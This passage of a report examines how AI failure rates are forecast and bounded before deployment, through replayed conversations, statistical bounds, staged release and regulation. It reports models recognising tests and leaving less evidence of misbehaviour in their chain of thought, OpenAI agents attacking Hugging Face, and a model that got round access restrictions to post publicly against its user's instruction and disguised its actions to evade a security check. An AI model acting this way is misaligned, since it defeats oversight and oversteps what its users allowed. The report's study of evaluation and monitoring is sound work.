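Williams and colleagues tested whether outside researchers, who don't have a developer's private conversations, could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower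 failure rate 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

The graders use a model's chain of thought to judge honesty, but outsiders usually can't read that either. When the graders didn't have it, the average error for these failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and actual rates. The forecasts were much worse for six failures related to tool use, such as false claims about completed tasks. The paper reports that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure must have been calculated differently from the paper's average error of 3.6 for all eight honesty failures, which include these six, so the size of the gap is unclear.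 It makes sense that these forecasts were worse, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations used had at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk situations, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models in both rankings. They are unsure whether ordinary conversations reveal something about high-risk behaviour, or whether both methods mostly measure common failures. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

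Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, but they can't check the forecasts without the real failure rates. Those rates come from OpenAI, which also built the models, chose the graders and ran the study.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since used replay before several releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The card forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards took effect.

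Nobody has published a fair test of those forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the replay process had changed too much for the company to compare the forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates. The new forecast for harassment was 8.6 in 100,000 replies, compared with the earlier figure of 56, but OpenAI expected about the same amount of harmful content overall as with GPT-5.5. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from changes in measurement rather than in the model.

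For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, OpenAI compared one set of replayed conversations with another, so that biases shared by both would cancel. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work, among other changes. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so with about 20 kinds of failure, as in the earlier study, we would expect about two false alarms. But the replay environment had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

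OpenAI partly checked one forecast. Replayed coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when its employees used the model. It gave no figures for this comparison, and some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of the model.

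To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The grader flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But this replay was less convincing as real use than the earlier replay of ChatGPT conversations. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the earlier replay. The earlier figure comes from a mixture of models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

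When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, compared with 53% fewer in the original results. Astra may still have recognised some tests without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Because the grader relied on the chain of thought, some of the apparent improvement could come from the grader missing more misbehaviour, although the most destructive actions would probably be obvious without it.

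### What the retailer could learn from a month of conversations

Suppose the retailer replays one message from each of last month's 50,000 requests, and its graders find no severe violations. The zero-failure rule then gives an upper limit of 0.006%, which is below the target of one in 10,000 (0.01%).

However, this limit applies to single replies. An agent may ask for an order number in its first reply and pay the wrong person in its third. In the replay, the new agent also continues a conversation that the old agent began, so it may inherit a good question it wouldn't have asked or a mistake it wouldn't have made. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiment was preliminary and mostly concerned chat. For refunds, the retailer should at least include the messages just before a payment.

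The limit also depends on what the graders can detect. If they missed about half of all wrong refunds both in the replay and after launch, the forecast would match the later measurement, but the true rate would be twice as high. Staff would have to read a sample of the replies independently to discover this.

Replay also reveals little about work that isn't in the sample. In its July report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI described the absolute rate of severe misbehaviour in its employees' coding tasks as low. Days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traces the attack to especially difficult hacking exercises, and a random sample of everyday coding tasks would contain few situations like that.

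Even for the kind of work sampled, replaying conversations can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and the retailer would need almost 17 years to collect ten million requests. Developers could instead replay more of the riskiest conversations and correct for oversampling them, or extrapolate from near misses as Jones and colleagues did.

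## Which claims hold when the deployment environment is uncertain

Replaying last month's conversations makes a test resemble real use, but some of next month's customers will raise issues that no past customer mentioned. Suppose the retailer has only its 200 benchmark tasks, in which the agent committed no severe violation, and doesn't know exactly which requests will arrive. It can still make a claim about deployment if it states how much it expects those requests to differ from the tasks.

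### Two shops that fit the same test

Imagine two shops, A and B. In both, 98% of requests are of kinds that the benchmark covers, and the agent never commits a violation on them. The other 2% are of kinds that no benchmark task covers, such as a daughter asking for a refund on behalf of her late father. In shop A, the agent handles these requests safely. In shop B, it commits a violation on every one, which adds up to 1,000 violations a month.

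The retailer can't use the test to find out which shop it is running, because a clean result is equally probable in both. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A against B after the test = odds before the test × P(results in A)/P(results in B) = odds before the test × 1.

Running 200,000 more tasks of the same kinds would leave the odds unchanged. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a general version of this result. Let *o* be everything an evaluator observes and *z* whatever remains hidden. Then every rule *q* for how the hidden part depends on the observed part gives a complete description of the world,

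*p*_q(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*),

and all these descriptions imply the same observations. Their example is the number of recorded cases in an epidemic. Many infections with poor detection could produce the same count as fewer infections with good detection, and counting more cases in the same way wouldn't settle the matter.

Reynolds traces the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if people examined them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only on emeralds that nobody has examined yet. In the same way, the agent's clean record fits both the hypothesis that it applies the refund policy safely and the hypothesis that it does so only when the customer is writing about their own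 order.

To extend a benchmark result to new cases, evaluators need knowledge beyond the result itself, just as we expect emeralds to be green because we know something about minerals besides the colour of those we have seen. Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can support such an extension: samples from the target setting, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge about which differences are important, and replications in new settings. Adding more tasks written by the same rules as the existing ones provides none of these.

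### Two bounds on the failure rate

The retailer can quantify its assumption. Let *p* be the highest failure rate consistent with its test results. For 200 tasks with no failures, the zero-failure limit gives *p* = 1.5% at 95% confidence.

The mix bound covers the possibility that familiar requests arrive in different proportions. Let *t*(*x*) be the share of case type *x* in the test, *u*(*x*) its share in use, and *f*(*x*) the agent's failure rate on it, which we assume is the same in both. If no type is more than *G* times as common in use as in the test, then *u*(*x*) is at most *G* × *t*(*x*), and so

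failure rate in use = sum of *u*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) ≤ *G* × sum of *t*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) ≤ *G* × *p*.

With *G* = 4, the limit is 6%. The agent would reach it if it failed only on types that are four times as common among customers as in the benchmark.

The novelty bound covers requests unlike anything in the test. If they make up a share *e* of uses, the worst case is that the agent fails on all of them. If the remaining requests have the same mix as the test, then

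failure rate in use ≤ (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e*.

With *e* = 2%, this is 0.98 × 1.5% + 2%, or about 3.5%. If the mix of familiar requests also changes, *G* × *p* replaces *p* in the formula.

| Assumption about use | Upper limit after 200 clean tasks | Upper limit after 30,000 clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the test | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| No type more than 4 times as common | 6% | 0.04% |
| 2% of requests unlike any task | 3.5% | 2.01% |
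| Both differences | 7.9% | 2.04% |

More testing fully compensates for a known change in the mix, since a retailer that expects *G* = 4 can run four times as many tasks, but it barely helps with novelty. Even if the agent never failed on a familiar request, the novelty bound would stay at 2%, 200 times the retailer's limit of one violation in 10,000 requests. To support that limit by testing familiar requests alone, the retailer would have to know that fewer than five of its 50,000 monthly requests are unfamiliar.

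*G* is hard to choose because it has to hold for every distinction that affects whether the agent fails, including distinctions the retailer hasn't thought of. Complex requests made up 20% of the benchmark and half of what customers sent, and that distinction alone suggests *G* = 2.5. But if complaints about five orders are 1% of the tasks and 10% of the requests, *G* has to be at least 10. When the retailer knows the failure rate for each type of request, reweighting gives a more precise answer, but 200 tasks without a violation don't provide those rates.

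If staff compared 1,000 past requests with the benchmark and found 20 with no counterpart, they could estimate *e* at 2%. This estimate depends on staff recognising unfamiliar requests. They would probably miss a request from a customer who shares a name with someone else, because it looks like any other request.

The retailer can also lower the novelty bound by changing the system. If the agent passed nine out of ten unfamiliar requests to staff, *e* would fall to 0.2%, and 30,000 clean tasks would support a limit of 0.21%, which is much better but still 21 times too high. A payment system that returns money only to the account that paid protects better against wrong payments, because it works even on requests that nobody imagined.

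Neither bound holds when the same request leads to a different result in deployment than in testing. This would happen with the retailer's Christmas refund policy, or with an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The bounds are deliberately pessimistic, and the real rate may be close to zero. When evidence supports only a range, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in that range. A retailer whose staff approve every payment might accept the agent at any rate from zero to 3.5%. It couldn't justify automatic refunds, because a 3.5% rate would mean about 1,700 severe violations a month.

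### Wording a conditional claim

A reliability claim should state its assumptions so that people can tell when it no longer applies. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the range of tasks, users and conditions the claim covers. For an AI system, it should include the tools the system uses, expected changes over time, and whether anyone may try to trick it.

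The retailer could write its claim like this:

| Part of the claim | The retailer's wording |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | The agent pays the wrong person or reveals one customer's details to another |
| Operating envelope | Written requests in English about existing orders, without photos or known fraud attempts |
| Period | October and November, before the Christmas refund policy begins |
| System version | The model, instructions, tools and payment rules in use on the day of the test |
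| Limit | At most 3.5% of requests |
| Confidence | 95%, if the assumptions below are correct |
| Assumption about familiar requests | They have the same mix as the test, which staff checked against last month's records |
| Assumption about unfamiliar requests | They make up at most 2%, based on a review of 1,000 past requests |

The 95% confidence level accounts only for random variation in the test sample. If the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its assumptions is wrong, its total chance of error could be as high as 15%.

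The retailer also has to enforce the envelope. If nothing stops a customer from attaching a photo, the agent will receive requests that the claim excludes, and the retailer has to route those requests to staff or count them as part of *e*. The retailer should draw the envelope before testing. If it waits for the results and then excludes whatever the agent got wrong, the claim will look stronger than the evidence supports.

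Which failures count matters as much as the limit on their rate. Pan and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The retailer's definition covers only payments and privacy, so it would exclude a similar mistake. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the information to answer and asks a person for help. This is sensible for a severe-violation rate, but an agent that handed over every request would have no severe violations, so the retailer needs a separate limit on how often the agent hands requests over.

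Pan and colleagues recommend recording any change to the model, its information sources or its tools, and retesting whatever the change affects. After a change to the refund instructions, for example, the retailer could retest payments but not parcel tracking if it has good reason to think the two are independent.

### Sound findings that do not form a chain

A conditional claim often combines several studies, so Reynolds's warning about joining separate findings applies. His main example is an invented law firm in Ontario that wants to use an AI research assistant. The developer reports a high score for the underlying model on legal questions that come with all the necessary texts. The assistant has to find the relevant cases itself and draft a memo for a lawyer to review.

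Suppose the model answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in the product's drafts. One memo in five could still omit a case that determines the answer. The benchmark didn't test whether the product could find cases, and the review study counted only fabricated citations, so multiplying the two percentages wouldn't reveal the omissions.

Reynolds calls this problem spurious adjacency: the studies seem to connect only because both are about legal work. A subtler problem, transmission failure, can occur even when both studies use the same systems, requests and definition of a defect. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the state of its draft and *Z* the state of the final memo. The firm wants

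*P*(*Z* | *B*) = sum over draft states of *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × *P*(*D* | *B*).

A study of lawyers' reviews usually provides *P*(*Z* | *D*), the probability of each review result *Z* given the draft state *D*, averaged over all systems. The firm can use this instead of *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) if the benchmark score *B* adds no information about the review result once the draft state is known. This condition may not hold if high-scoring systems make mistakes that are harder to notice.

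Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts. The numbers are made up, but the pattern follows Reynolds's example.

| | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts with a defect | 35 | 5 |
| Typical defect | Invented citation | Omitted case |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 34 | 2 |
| Defective final memos | 1 | 3 |
| Forecast from the average catch rate | 3.5 | 0.5 |

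Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, an average catch rate of 90%. Applying that average to both systems underestimates the better system's final defects by a factor of six and ranks the systems in the wrong order.

Reynolds anticipates the objection that this adds nothing to Kane's theory of test validity, which already requires evaluators to support every assumption. He agrees that Kane's theory can accommodate the problem, but argues that evaluators need a procedure for finding it when different organisations produced the studies. The procedure is useful for comparing written descriptions of two studies, but the firm would need knowledge of legal work to recognise that omissions are harder to catch than inventions.

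The firm can avoid most of the chain by testing the finished product on its own requests. Reynolds imagines a test with 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. The firm decides before seeing the results that it will accept a defect rate of at most 3% after review, at 95% confidence, and no citations to sources that can't be found.

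| Requests | Defective final memos | 95% limit on the defect rate | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Rejected |

These results, which Reynolds made up, would justify using the product for termination clauses but not for notice periods, although both are employment law. They wouldn't show that the benchmark had predicted anything, because the product's benchmark score is the same for every request and so can't explain why only some memos are defective. The firm would be basing its decision on the local test instead of the benchmark.

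### Replacing an assumption with observation

The retailer can collect the same kind of direct evidence by releasing the agent in stages, starting with a small share of live requests and increasing the share only if the results are good enough. If the retailer chooses the requests at random, they include unfamiliar ones in their real proportions, so it doesn't have to guess *e* for that period.

Suppose the retailer considers shops A and B equally likely. After 200 benchmark tasks, the probability of B is still 50%. The agent then handles 100 randomly chosen live requests without a violation. In shop B, the chance of this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, while in shop A it is certain. The probability of B falls to

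(0.5 × 0.13)/(0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1) = 12%.

After 300 clean live requests, it is 0.2%. The retailer has therefore learned more about this question from a hundred live requests than it could have from any number of old tasks.

Shop B was easy to rule out because the agent failed on every unfamiliar request. If it had failed on only one in 50, its overall violation rate would be 0.04%, and it would have an 89% chance of handling 300 requests without a violation. The retailer needs larger stages to detect such an agent. In the following plan, each stage lasts 18 days, and after the first stage, the upper limits come from live requests alone.

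| Share of traffic | Live requests | Upper limit before the stage | Violations expected at that limit, without early stopping | Upper limit if no violation occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 3.5% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1.0% | 30 | 0.09% |
| 100% | 30,000 | 0.09% | 27 | 0.009% |

If the retailer gave the agent all its traffic immediately, a violation rate of 3.5% would lead to about 1,000 violations in the same 18 days. Increasing traffic in stages keeps the number in the tens, even at the highest rates consistent with earlier results. The retailer could reduce it further with a stopping rule: after the first severe violation, return all requests to staff, repair the agent and start again with 1% of traffic.

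A rule this strict would stop most agents whose true violation rate is half the permitted one, as would a test of 30,000 tasks. The retailer could allow one violation and make the last stage longer, but it has to decide this in advance. If it dismisses a violation as a one-off after seeing it, the upper limits in the table no longer hold.

Staged release still requires some assumptions. Results from volunteers or the retailer's own employees may not apply to other customers, and results from October may not apply to December, when the mix of requests and the refund policy both change. To predict next month's results from the current ones, the retailer has to assume how much will change.

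### Failures that monitoring misses

The table assumed that the retailer detects every violation. A customer who receives someone else's refund has little reason to report it. If monitoring detects each violation with probability *d*, then *n* requests without a detected violation give an upper limit of about

3/(*n* × *d*).

With *d* = 0.5, the limit after all three stages rises from 0.009% to 0.018%, which is above the retailer's target. The retailer could estimate *d* by adding staged violations to the records and checking what share its reviewers find, although real violations may be harder to spot.

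The agent may also change during the 54 days that the stages take. An unchanged average score after an update is weak evidence that the agent still handles each request the same way. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions typically moved by 6.8 points, up for some questions and down for others. The experiment changed the questions, not the model, but gains and losses after an update can cancel out in the same way.

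Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, criticise comparing systems using deployment records that weren't collected to measure reliability. In California, companies that test driverless cars have had to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The companies drive on different roads and choose their own tests, so a lower rate may reflect easier conditions. Federal crash reports don't include the miles driven, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

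A shop can easily make the same mistakes. Suppose its new agent receives 12 complaints and its old one receives 20. If the new agent handled 5,000 requests and the old one 45,000, the new agent's complaint rate is more than five times as high. Even that comparison would be unfair if the new agent had received harder requests, or if only its replies had a complaint button.

Lin and colleagues accept some operational evidence, citing a study that compared crash rates over 7.14 million miles in Waymo's driverless cars with a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's mileage records made the comparison possible, but the company's involvement makes independent replication more important. Their criticism mostly concerns comparisons between systems. A retailer checking only whether its own agent stays below a limit on violations has fewer problems, because it can define the violations and count the requests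 itself.

### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company had to rely on this kind of monitoring. OpenAI gave some employees access to an unreleased general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored its work. The company found new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, so it paused access and restored it after changing the model and its safeguards.

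In one case, the model was competing in a public challenge to train a small language model efficiently. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on external access and then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model disguised its actions so that an automatic security check wouldn't block them.

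A test that ended when the model met a barrier might have been adequate for an earlier model. The new model kept trying after it met the barrier, and the test didn't cover what it did next. A new ability can therefore increase *e* even when users send the same requests. Individual actions could also look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something the user had forbidden, so the company began monitoring complete sequences.

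OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and reports that improving the model on them made it behave more safely in use. It also replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low in severity. After several weeks of renewed access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

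The account supports limited release as a way to find unexpected failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the model performed or how many serious failures its monitoring might have missed. The new tests are also based on past failures, so they may miss failures that come from a new ability. Pausing couldn't undo everything either. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

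OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review is necessary because employees and outside users do different things with a model, so success with employees doesn't remove the need for assumptions about *G* and *e*.

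### European law and the NIST drafts

Regulators and standards bodies ask for several parts of a conditional claim. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 10 covers assumptions about what the data measure, as Mukundan and colleagues point out.

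The retailer's agent would probably not count as high-risk, but software that screens job applicants generally would. These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved their start date to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The methods in this field can support a provider's declaration of accuracy on a specified test. The accuracy that users can expect is a forecast, so it also needs evidence about how their cases differ from the test. An accuracy figure given without the conditions under which it holds would give a hospital or employer little basis for deciding whether it applies to them. No test before release can establish consistent performance throughout a system's life, so providers also need evidence from use. The Act separately requires them to monitor high-risk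 systems after they reach the market. The word "appropriate" also leaves open what failure rate is acceptable, and test data cannot settle that.

NIST released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 as a draft for voluntary use. It covers choosing goals and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. The draft's advice on statistical uncertainty and qualified claims would help a retailer avoid presenting a score of 90% on 200 tasks as a promise of how the system will perform with its customers.

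Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, argues that the draft focuses too much on capability and recommends adding that study's reliability measures. It also recommends that evaluators distinguish between systems that assist people and systems that act alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough for the first but not the second.

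These additions would give the retailer much better information about how its agent behaves in a test, but not about how many of the retailer's requests are unlike the test tasks. Princeton University reports that its findings are consistent with field reports of agents performing worse in deployment, but this doesn't show that its measures predict failure rates in use. The retailer also needs evidence from its own operations on whether the agent works better assisting a person than acting alone, since adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve the result.

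Other guidance leaves this gap open or addresses it separately. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network for measuring advanced AI, published a practice document on evaluations, but it does not cover how to interpret results (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to the retailer's problem. The draft, open for comment until 6 October, proposes a four-stage method for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, with tests that each organisation adapts to its own goals.

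The Princeton researchers also recommend incident reporting modelled on aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously. The retailer could use such reports to find unfamiliar requests to add to its test, but not to estimate how often those requests lead to failures.
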